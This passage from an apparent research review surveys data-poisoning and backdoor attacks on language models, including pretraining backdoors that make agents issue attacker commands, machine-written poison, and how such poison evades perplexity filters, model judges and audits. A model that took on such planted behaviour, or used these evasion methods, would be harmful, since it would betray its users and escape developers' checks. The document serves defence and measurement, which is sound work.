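Success fell as the answers got longer. With one exact word mentioned once, the average was 33.7% for answers of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Longer answers may be harder to write, and a follow-up test on one model suggests that the planted word's varying position also matters. When the word always came in the same part of the sample answers, success at 1,000 words rose from 13.2% to as much as 45.6% when the planted words were years, with the task and the length unchanged. A single word at an unpredictable point in a long answer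 seems to give the model too weak a signal to learn from.

### The developer's training settings

How well the same 10 samples worked depended heavily on how the victim model was trained. A developer can compute the training loss on the response alone, as in the main *PoisonForge* runs, or on the instruction as well. When the team included the instruction, mean success on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The team attributes this to the instructions containing nothing poisoned, so that more of each update goes towards learning harmless text. The effect varied widely by model. Success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% against Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% against Gemma-2-9B. Including the instruction is therefore an easy precaution, but a developer can't rely on it.

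An even larger difference came from the choice between full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Mean success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. The team again suspects dilution, this time across parameters. However, its full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, and learning rate had a large effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Until someone tests the two factors separately, it is safer to attribute the difference to the training setup as a whole.

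The success rate also depends on the number of training passes. In the 2023 classification experiment, stopping after two passes instead of ten cut it from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. The headline counts of poisoned samples don't include repeat passes. In *PoisonForge*, for example, the model makes six passes over 10 poisoned samples, which amounts to training on 60 poisoned examples.

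### A backdoor in an agent

All these experiments measured the model straight after training on the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* instead planted a backdoor in pretraining and followed it through the rest of a developer's training process. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data only, using fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning, to make it an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands.

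The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run an attacker's code. The team tested two kinds of trigger: an odd string that an attacker would have to get the agent to read, and ordinary text that could appear in a particular victim's own requests.

The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.7% with the ordinary-text trigger, but 凤凰网's press report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) rightly cautioned readers about what that figure means. The team drew 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test requests and counted a request as a success if any of the 32 contained the command. The paper's appendix also gives the much lower rate for single answers.

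| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least 1 in 32 | Ordinary text, single answer | Odd string, at least 1 in 32 | Odd string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rationale for the generous count is that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But the other studies here score single answers, so the comparable figure is 50.9%.

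Repeating a request helps an attacker less than the single-answer rates suggest. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per answer of triggering the backdoor, about 44% of requests would trigger it at least once in 32 tries. The team saw 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in a minority of requests. Both measures count answers that contain the command, not commands that ran, although another model judged nearly all of a sample of the commands workable.

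Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the 1-in-32 figure was 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, and it changed little in the later stages. The team thinks the freshly pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format, so fine-tuning on harmless conversations made the backdoor more apparent. A developer who tested the model before fine-tuning could easily have missed it.

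These results come from documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose. When the team instead used sample conversations that showed the behaviour, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%.

### How little poison the agent attack needs

At 0.1%, the poison came to about 100 million tokens. The paper gives no document count for that rate. The team also tested two lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the odd-string trigger. At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 answers for 0.8% of requests. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so for 1.4%. The comparable run at 0.1% reached 20.0%.

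The effect at 2,500 documents is probably real, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But it is tiny, at 14 requests in 1,000, or seven single answers in 10,000, and it comes from a single training run. The smaller dose also scored higher than the larger one, which shows how noisy these figures are.

The 92.7% was measured with the other trigger, so it should not be combined with this result. With the ordinary-text trigger, 2,500 documents had no effect after full post-training in the two smaller models, and the team did not try that number on the largest. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run.

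### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models are usually easier to poison, while *PoisonForge* found no significant link between size and success over 864 configurations (a partial correlation of 0.05). The results conflict less than they seem to, because Bowen's team compared models within each family, whereas *PoisonForge* grouped models into three size bands and pooled the families. Differences between families could therefore hide an effect of size in the *PoisonForge* data.

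The *PoisonForge* averages for the main task partly support this. Among the Qwen-2 models, mean success rises from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then falls to 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rises with size for Qwen-3 and, barely, for Llama, but falls slightly for Gemma-2, which also showed the reverse trend in the earlier study. Some of these gaps are only two or three points, well within the variation between runs, so I would not rely much on them individually, but the overall pattern is consistent with a modest effect of size within families.

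The agent experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because all three sizes saw the same text and the same poison. Average success rose with each increase in model size. But the smaller models' results varied widely between training runs, and the 1.7-billion-parameter agent scored from 24.4% to 83.5% with the ordinary-text trigger. In a side test with the odd string, one run of that size reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% with the same number. The smaller model's corpus was less than half as large, which may have helped, but that run also beat all three runs of the same size that had four times its poison rate. With that much noise, a trend over three small models is weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

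In the 2023 experiment with useless output, larger models were less vulnerable, and in the *PoisonForge* data the design of the attack and the developer's settings mattered much more than model size. Some increase in vulnerability with size would still be unsurprising, because larger models generally learn from fewer examples.

### Do harder behaviours need more samples?

Souly and colleagues left this question open. The counts in the previous section suggest that the answer is yes, since the hidden command planted by Pallakonda and colleagues took roughly ten times as many samples as the switch to German. But the experiments also differed in their models, number of passes and definition of success. The pretraining results are hard to compare too, because the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish only had to work at the end of pretraining, whereas the agent backdoor had to survive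 all later training.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's commercial models with the same three datasets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the political bias almost to the top of the scale. With the same number of samples, most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, and only GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well, at the highest dose of 100. The clean examples may explain part of this difference. In the bias dataset they were unrelated passages from books, but in the code dataset they were secure answers to similar requests, so the model had to learn an exception to them.

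Success also varied widely between behaviours in *PoisonForge*, which kept the number of poisoned samples at 10. With five mentions per sample, models inserted a year in 77.9% of answers but a famous person's name in only 12.7%. They seem to have learned a general rule for years, since most of the years they wrote had never appeared in the poisoned samples, whereas they mostly repeated the few names they had seen. In a small test on another writing task, doubling the samples to 20 raised success in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. Some behaviours that models fail to learn from 10 samples may therefore just need more samples.

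However, a behaviour that sounds complicated isn't always hard to teach. Inserting any year is more abstract than inserting one particular year, yet it succeeded more often (77.9% against 64.5%). In the study by Pallakonda and colleagues, agents had to issue a hidden command without mentioning it in their replies. Teaching them not to mention it took no separate training, because the replies in the poisoned samples never mentioned the command and the models copied that. An unmodified model that saw the same command in its history mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

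The results for the two triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also suggest that the difficulty of teaching a behaviour may depend more on how far it is from what the model would plausibly do anyway than on how many parts it has. The trigger based on a whole family of ordinary phrases worked far better than the one based on a single fixed string, even though it sounds harder to recognise. This is probably partly because the ordinary-text trigger was tested on setup tasks, in which running outside code is a fairly normal step, whereas the team deliberately excluded such tasks from the fixed-string test.

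Harder behaviours probably need more poisoned samples, but nobody yet knows how many more. To find out, a study would have to teach the same model an easy and a hard behaviour, with the same clean data and training settings, and measure how many samples each needs.

When placing the samples costs close to a fixed fee, cheap text becomes more valuable as the number of samples rises, because only the cost of writing grows with each one. A person could write ten short stories in an afternoon. For the agent backdoor, the researchers had a language model write documents covering 10,000 technical topics in dozens of styles. Even the 50,000 documents in the weaker test would have been a huge job to write by hand.

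## Experiments that compare machine-written and hand-made poison

A generator, the language model that writes the poisoned samples, saves an attacker labour, and it might also help in two other ways. If models learned more readily from fluent samples, the attacker would need fewer of them, which would lower *N* in the earlier cost formula. If fluent samples were harder to notice, more of them would survive inspection, which would raise *s*.

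### AutoPoison

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, the first automated pipeline for poisoning instruction data. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write answers for the two behaviours described earlier, promoting a brand and refusing harmless requests. They replaced 1% to 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 training examples with these, then fine-tuned OPT, an open-weight model family from Meta, at sizes from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

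For comparison, the researchers made cruder samples without a generator. In the brand version, they inserted one fixed phrase at a random point in the existing answer, and in the refusal version, they gave the same stock reply to every instruction. They scored all the samples on perplexity, coherence (how closely an answer relates to its instruction) and MAUVE (how closely a whole set of answers resembles the clean set).

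| Samples | Perplexity (lower is smoother) | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand, hand-made | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand, machine-written | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Refusal, hand-made | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal, machine-written | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The machine-written samples were more fluent in both cases, as measured by perplexity. The crude brand samples scored better on the other two measures because, apart from one stray phrase, each was almost entirely the original answer. GPT-4 had written those originals, so even the "hand-made" brand samples were mostly machine-written text.

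The fluent refusals were more predictable than the clean answers, but GPT-4 graded them much lower. On a standard set of chatbot questions, clean answers averaged 8.07 out of 10, answers with the brand 7.95 and refusals 4.36. A developer who screens for helpfulness could therefore catch many samples that a fluency check would pass.

Models trained on the machine-written samples also mentioned the brand more often than models trained on the same number of crude samples. The comparison for refusals is less fair because the study counted only refusals that gave a reason, and the stock reply never gave a specific one.

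The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a language model already assigns fairly high probability to another model's text, so it can learn the poisoned answers without much change. The brand result may also have a simpler explanation, since a phrase inserted at random has no surrounding context to help a model predict it.

Neither kind of poison noticeably lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This was weak evidence that the poison was stealthy, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about 25% with or without it, the same as guessing on four-option questions. *PoisonForge* tested more capable models and found that its poison changed their benchmark scores by less than one percentage point.

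All of AutoPoison's victim models are now old. The brand attack worked less well on the newest, Llama-2-7B, than on OPT or the first Llama at poison rates up to 5%. The smallest dose was 520 samples, far more than the 50 to 90 later used to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The study therefore shows that fluent samples had more effect at the same dose, but not how few would have been enough.

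### Fewer samples, or better-chosen ones

The clearest evidence that a generator can reduce the number of poisoned samples needed comes from text classifiers, which only sort texts into categories. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite training texts in a distinctive style that served as the trigger. At a 1% poison rate, this attack worked at least as well as older methods did at 5%.

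In a set of 6,920 film reviews, 1% is about 69 samples. The rewritten reviews had a success rate of 92.0%, compared with 19.1% for an older style-transfer program imitating the same style and 19.2% for a fixed sentence inserted into each review. In another style, GPT-3.5's success rate was only 26.1%. The choice of style evidently mattered a great deal, and a generator makes it easy to try many styles.

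The advantage of rewriting also shrank when the inserted sentence already worked well. In a further test, the team used a clean classifier to select the most effective samples for each method. On the film reviews, the inserted sentence then succeeded 86.1% of the time and rewriting succeeded 96.7% of the time. Both methods exceeded 99% on two of the other three datasets.

For chat models, the subject of the samples can matter more than their fluency. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to speak negatively about a chosen topic. They compared two sets of poisoned samples, each making up 1% of the training data. The same OpenAI model wrote the answers in both sets, but one set used random instructions, as in AutoPoison, and the other used instructions about the topic.

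When the topic was a politician, the model gave negative answers 10.5% of the time after training on the random set and 44.5% after training on the topical one. For a technology company, the figures were 34.5% and 72.0%. Since the same model wrote both sets, differences in fluency are unlikely to explain such large gaps. Samples about the target evidently teach the behaviour more efficiently, and a person could choose that topic as well as a machine could. Yan and colleagues say they used ChatGPT to write the instructions because it was cheap, and that people could have written them instead.

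### AutoBackdoor

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2025) is the most direct test on newer chat models. A language-model agent chose the trigger, wrote the samples, revised the awkward ones and launched the training. The researchers compared the results with several manually designed attacks. The crudest of these put a meaningless token into the user's request.

Each training set had 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 200 poisoned ones. The behaviours included recommending a particular brand and stating a falsehood about a company. The table gives success rates in per cent, with AutoBackdoor first and the crude method second.

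| Model and behaviour | 10 samples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, brand | 60.7 / 60.3 | 66.1 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 76.7 | 96.3 / 94.7 |
| Mistral-7B, brand | 46.3 / 36.0 | 74.1 / 74.6 | 92.8 / 90.4 | 94.2 / 94.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, brand | 30.8 / 30.1 | 62.8 / 64.5 | 82.5 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, falsehood | 25.5 / 39.2 | 90.2 / 96.1 | 95.3 / 97.1 | 98.3 / 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B, falsehood | 60.8 / 41.2 | 100 / 90.2 | 100 / 96.1 | 100 / 97.5 |
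| Qwen-2.5-7B, falsehood | 13.1 / 15.7 | 23.3 / 47.1 | 43.7 / 52.9 | 63.1 / 82.4 |

AutoBackdoor did better in 12 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other 12, and on average it was 1.2 points behind. Against a variant of the crude method, it did better in 5, tied in 2 and did worse in 17. The paper's results don't support its claim that automated poisoning is more effective than hand-made poisoning.

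Many of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The test set had only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points. The paper also reports two different success rates for the brand behaviour on Llama with 200 samples, 96.3% in one place and 91.4% in another, and many of the differences between methods are smaller than that. An unpoisoned Llama already named the brand in about 33% of its answers to such questions, so the 60.7% with 10 samples is a gain of roughly 27 points.

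### How the stealth score was made

The paper reports a much clearer advantage for AutoBackdoor on stealth, where it scored 5.00 out of 5 in every setting. The crude method scored about 2, and the more careful manual attacks scored between 2.5 and 3.7.

GPT-4 assigned these scores based on the user's request alone, without the answer. The scoring guide included the token used by the crude method among its examples of suspicious features, so that method was almost certain to score low. AutoBackdoor's agent had already revised or discarded samples in which the trigger looked unnatural, so it had selected for the same quality that the scoring rewarded.

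The score shows that AutoBackdoor's requests look ordinary, as expected when the trigger is a common phrase people use when asking about the topic. A reviewer might still notice the poison, because the planted brand or falsehood is in the answer. A developer who counted the brands recommended in a dataset's answers might find a planted brand without reading the requests.

The same limitation applies to the paper's detection test, in which GPT-4 judged whether a request contained a trigger. It flagged nearly all of the crude requests, 40% to 70% of those from the more careful manual attacks, and as few as 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 flagged clean requests, so some of that 5% to 8% could be false alarms.

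### Removing the backdoor

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors from Llama after training it on 200 poisoned samples. Further fine-tuning on 200 clean examples cut the success rate of AutoBackdoor's brand behaviour from 96.3% to 73.5%, and the crude version's from 94.7% to 72.6%. For the falsehood, the machine-made backdoor was easier to weaken. Its success rate fell to 68.8%, while the crude one's fell to 79.0%.

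Two other defences, pruning (which deletes the model's less important weights) and CleanGen (which replaces suspicious words as the model writes), gave similarly mixed results. Both did slightly worse against AutoBackdoor than against the crude method in the brand test, but better in the falsehood test.

Only the results for CROW, a defence that trains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer, clearly support the paper's claim that machine-made backdoors are harder to remove. After CROW, the brand backdoor remained at 89.8% for AutoBackdoor and 72.3% for the crude method, and the falsehood backdoor at 93.1% and 70.6%. The researchers suspect that a natural trigger causes no abrupt change inside the model for CROW to smooth out. This explanation is plausible but untested.

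Clean training worked much better in a third task, where a phrase in a scientific paper made a 14-billion-parameter model recommend acceptance. This backdoor was weak even before the clean training, succeeding 8% of the time when a tenth of the training data was poisoned and 56% when half was. Three passes over new clean reviews removed it at every poison rate. Clean training may have worked better here because the reviews closely matched the poisoned task, whereas the 200 clean examples in the other tests came from a general instruction set. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues removed most of a backdoor with training aimed at the planted behaviour.

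### Why the two studies disagree

AutoPoison suggests that fluent samples work better than clumsy ones, while AutoBackdoor suggests that they work about as well but are less conspicuous. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the hand-made samples were clumsy in different parts. In AutoPoison, the clumsy part was the answers, which the model learns to write. In AutoBackdoor, it was the trigger in the request, and the answers in the paper's examples are about equally fluent for every method.

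A meaningless token makes a good trigger because it appears nowhere else in the data, so the model can easily connect it with the planted behaviour. A natural phrase is harder to spot, but it also appears in many ordinary contexts in the model's training text. Better writing may therefore help in the answer but do little for the trigger, or even weaken it.

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline credited to AutoPoison, but this baseline only used a chatbot to suggest a trigger word, so it doesn't test the effect of fluent answers. The suggested word was not reliably better or worse than a meaningless token. With 40 poisoned samples among 4,000, the word cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 20% on judging sentiment, while the token cut it by 47%. On sorting requests by subject, the word cut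 accuracy by 86% and the token by 58%.

For an attacker, a generator mainly reduces the work of writing samples and probably helps them survive some checks. The evidence that it also reduces the number of samples needed is weaker, because it comes from experiments on classifiers and from an AutoPoison baseline that a careful person could easily have improved. None of these studies compares a generator with a skilled writer who composes each answer, so they can't show whether machines write better poison than people do or only better than a fixed phrase.

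### What people notice

Most of these stealth results rely on automatic measures or on another language model's judgement, but *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a test with 34 students, who had to pick the one input in five that contained a trigger. They found whole-sentence triggers fairly easily when the sentence didn't suit the surrounding text, but topic triggers were much harder to find. Rewriting the sentences to fit their context hid them only partly, so the type of trigger seems to matter at least as much as how well it is written. The students also knew that each set contained a bad input, which a reviewer of a real dataset would not know.

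*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends the idea of a stylistic trigger from classifiers to generative models, and describes its machine-rewritten samples as substantially harder to detect. But You and colleagues acknowledge that a distinctive style can look out of place. They add that in some kinds of data, flawless grammar may reveal that text is machine-written. The film reviews they used had missing capitals and stray spaces, so they edited the machine-written samples by hand to match. Polished text would stand out less in the many instruction datasets that language models wrote.

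## Tests of filtering and its price

A developer can make poisoning more expensive by screening samples before training, which lowers *s* in the earlier cost formula. If only a tenth of the samples in the earlier example survived screening, instead of half, the attacker would have to place 1,000 samples rather than 200, and an attempt would cost $5,000 rather than $1,000.

Each extra sample also gives the developer another chance to discover the attack. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing any one planted sample. The chance that all *m* samples go unnoticed is then 0.99^*m*, which is 13% for 200 samples and less than 0.01% for 1,000. In practice one discovery often leads to others, since an attacker's samples may come from the same account or share a theme. A filter that deletes samples raises the attacker's costs, but it only helps the developer discover the attack if somebody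 looks at what it removes.

All of this depends on the filter catching a substantial share of the poisoned samples. If 95% of them survive, the attacker needs only about five extra samples for every 100 that must get through.

### Repeated and unusual text

Deduplication removes exact or near copies. It works against a stock reply pasted into hundreds of samples, but much less well against machine-written poison, because a generator can word each answer differently at no extra cost. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model leak other contributors' training questions. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned pairs with 5,040 ordinary mathematics pairs, then removed duplicates before running their detectors. The published detection rates are consistent with 98 poisoned answers remaining, so deduplication probably removed only two.

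A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches random tokens easily, but fluent poison can have lower perplexity than the clean data, as AutoPoison's refusals did. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a study of poisoned data offered to developers as a way to raise their benchmark scores, the poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than the clean ones on all three tasks. A filter set to flag at most 5% of clean samples caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none of the samples with a semantic trigger.

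Developers can also rank samples by training loss after brief fine-tuning, on the theory that a model learns poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones. The same study measured this filter with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The filter scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on the three tasks, which means it almost always ranked the poisoned sample as less suspicious. Removing the samples with the lowest loss would have worked very well on this data.

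*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), by contrast, planted biased refusals and found that discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether loss would be strongly informative, as in the other study, or useless, as it was here.

### Model judges

A language model can screen each sample before it is added to the training set. Crude poison contains detectable signs, such as a strange token or a harmful answer, but fluent poison may not. For example, GPT-4 flagged as few as 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's requests.

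The judge in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* assessed whole pairs on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy. It caught 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of the pairs it flagged were poisoned. Poison made up about 2% of the set, so picking pairs at random would have done as well. The best of the study's three anomaly detectors, CVDD, learns what normal text looks like. It caught 38.8% of the poison when it examined only the answers, and 36.9% of the pairs it flagged were poisoned.

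*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) tested judges under conditions that should have favoured them. The researchers told a "teacher" model to feel positively about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to the 52,000 general prompts in the Alpaca dataset. They then deleted every answer that visibly referred to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, with entries such as a one-line definition of a software term. Other models trained on it still picked up the preference. GPT-4.1, trained on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed as a control, named Reagan as its favourite president in 80% of answers.

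A judge given no information about the attack caught at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples, and one given a full description, including the target, caught at most 5.8%. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught about 4% to 5%. On a clean version of the data, the word filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%, so neither could usefully tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

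The same kinds of check had worked on cruder poison. Both caught every sample that contained an inserted token, and informed judges caught every sample in four other control datasets. But no single *Phantom Transfer* sample contains the planted preference in a recognisable form. The signal seems to be spread thinly over thousands of answers, so a judge that reads them one by one has almost nothing to detect.

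Low detection rates were almost guaranteed, though, because the researchers used GPT-5.1-mini both to delete suspicious samples while preparing the poison and as the defender's judge. An independent judge might do better, but the other defences also failed without this disadvantage. Four methods that look for unusual clusters or outliers in numerical representations of the samples left attack success rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 mini.

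Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more than the paper suggests. The paper calls the reductions marginal, which is fair for GPT-4.1, where the Reagan figure fell from 80% to 60%. In GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 78% to 24%, and the figures for Catholicism and Stalin fell by at least half. But the figure for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so paraphrasing isn't dependable either.

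The attack also needs much more access than most of those described so far. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and in smaller tests success depended on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with twice as many of each. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that conventional backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size. An outsider who slips a hundred samples into a large corpus could not expect this attack to work. It is a more realistic threat to a developer who takes a whole dataset from one supplier, or who trains on the output of a model that somebody else has instructed.

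### Recovering the hidden trait

In *GhostBusters*, a follow-up posted on November 26, 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned and clean *Phantom Transfer* datasets as a test case. They report that a method called GradDiff can identify the planted trait without supervision, so the developer doesn't have to guess the target first. This improves on the February defences, some of which failed even when given the target.

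More detailed figures appear in Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), but it is a satirical summary written by a language model, so they warrant caution. According to Barlark, GradDiff labelled the four targets as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, which is close enough to tell a developer where to look. A second method, which did require knowledge of the poison, identified the most influential samples. Replacing 1% of the poisoned samples with clean versions, chosen by this method, cut mentions of the target from 63% to 31%. The figure was 54% when a language model chose the samples and 61% when they were chosen at random.

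The test conditions were favourable because every poisoned answer had a clean counterpart, written for the same prompt without the hidden instruction. A developer who downloads a dataset has no such counterparts, although a trusted model could perhaps generate approximations. Barlark also reports that the methods were expensive to run and that early results in more realistic settings were negative. The work shows that the poison leaves a recoverable trace, but it does not provide a filter that developers could use routinely.

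### Filters that use the model's response to a sample

Some filters examine how a sample would change the model instead of how it reads. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculated each sample's gradient, which specifies how training on that sample would adjust the model's parameters. A gradient can be written as a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … σₖ measure how much of the adjustment goes in each of several independent directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares *p*ⱼ, and the filter's score is

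*H* = −(Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ) / log *k*, with *k* = 16.

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates the adjustment and near 1 when the adjustment is spread evenly across directions. The proposed explanation is that a clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach a link between trigger and response, which spreads the adjustment out. The filter plots the scores of the whole dataset and removes every sample that scores above the dip between the two peaks.

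The filter caught all the poison in 16 tests, covering four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a writing style with no inserted words. It also removed many clean samples. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that 42% to 46% of the removed samples were clean. An older method that clusters gradients had far fewer false alarms on that dataset but missed about a tenth of the poison.

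These tests were easier than those in *Phantom Transfer* because every poisoned answer ended with the same malicious link, which made the response conspicuous even when the trigger was stylistic. Poison also made up a tenth of the data in the main tests. Perfect detection is unlikely when the poisoned answers are fluent and promote a brand or a preference.

*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine text with images, had similarly strong results on 19 poisoned datasets. Three competing filters caught, on average, between 7% and 47% of the poison. With these datasets, a defender can compare an image with its caption, which isn't possible with plain instruction data.

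| Filter and study | Poison caught | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 0% to 2.8% | at most 5% |
| Uninformed model judge, *Phantom Transfer* | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Model judge, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | 4.1% | about 5% |
| CVDD on answers, same study | 38.8% | about 1% |
| Gradient scores, Zhao and colleagues | 100% | about 8% to 10% on one dataset |
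| Image-and-text filter, *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The approximate figures in the last column are calculated from each study's other measurements. The table can't be used to rank the filters because the rows cover different kinds of poison. The two high catch rates come from data in which either the planted answer was conspicuous or there were two media to compare.

### Checking the model and the supplier

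A developer can also train first and look for the planted behaviour afterwards. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests models for poison that biases their answers on one task. Its method searches for the affected task, then checks whether biased content keeps appearing there. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and the wrong one for 1. For 108 poisoned Qwen models, the counts were 61 and 20. In each run it also raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models in one set, and on one or two of 48 in another.

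Many of the attacks the method missed had barely worked. Only 53 of the Llama models and 49 of the Qwen models showed the planted behaviour in at least 60% of answers. When the researchers specified which task to examine, the method detected 49 and 46 of these respectively, so identifying the poisoned task was evidently harder than recognising the poison within it.

*Phantom Transfer* audited models by questioning them directly and having another model judge whether something was wrong. The judge flagged every test of a model with an ordinary planted preference, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on backdoors, where a trigger controls the preference. Petri, an automated auditing program that interrogates a model over many turns, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

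Auditing one batch alone can also mislead, as the German number lists showed. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating to satisfy a grading script, each with an instruction to cheat that way. Given this instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%. An audit therefore has to test the model trained on the final mixture. If it finds unwanted behaviour, further clean training may weaken it, as the earlier experiments showed.

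Provenance limits don't require the developer to detect poison by reading it. A developer can restrict who may contribute, cap the number of samples per account, or refuse datasets whose authors don't disclose how they made them. If each account may contribute ten samples, an attacker who must place 200 needs 20 accounts, however fluent or cheap the machine-written text is. The cap is of little use if the developer imports a whole dataset at once. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining provenance checks with audits of both the dataset and the trained model, but it didn't test how much poison provenance checks would stop.

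### The defender's bill

Screening data with a language model costs roughly the number of tokens it reads times the price per token. The table uses an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens and assumes each fine-tuning example is 500 tokens long.

| Data | Examples | Tokens | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fine-tuning set | 100,000 | 50 million | $50 |
| *Olmo 3* (7B, reasoning) | 2,268,468 | 1.1 billion | about $1,100 |
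| Rufus-Air | 9,014,929 | 4.5 billion | about $4,500 |
| Llama-Nemotron | over 40 million | over 20 billion | over $20,000 |
| Large pretraining corpus | – | 15 trillion | $15 million |

Actual costs would be higher. Worked reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, so the *Olmo 3* figure in particular is probably too low. The judge also has to read its instructions with each sample, which doubles the cost if they are as long as the sample. Reading everything three times to reduce random errors would bring the modest set to $300, plus a little for the written verdicts. The gradient filter is also cheap to run. At the 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample that Zhao and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 samples would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

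Reviewing false alarms can easily cost more than the screening itself. A filter that flags 5% of clean samples would flag about 5,000 in the modest set. At one minute per sample and $30 an hour, having a person review them would cost $2,500. Even if the set contained 100 poisoned samples and the filter caught them all, only about one in 51 flagged samples would be poisoned. A developer with plenty of data could discard everything flagged without review, but would then be less likely to learn of an attack.

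For pretraining data, the $15 million cost is a more serious obstacle, so a developer might check only a random 1% for $150,000. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. But if the judge recognised only 4.1% of poisoned documents, as in the crowdsourcing study, the chance of flagging even one would be about 10%, and that flag would be hard to find among a huge number of false alarms.

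Cost is therefore a poor reason not to screen fine-tuning data. Even the largest collection in the table would cost tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars to read, and most sets would cost far less. The harder problem is that a developer with more money can't raise the detection rate just by running the same judge more often. A $300 screen that finds nothing is good evidence against inserted tokens and openly harmful answers, but weak evidence against fluent poison that resembles the rest of the data.

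## Cost models and published price figures

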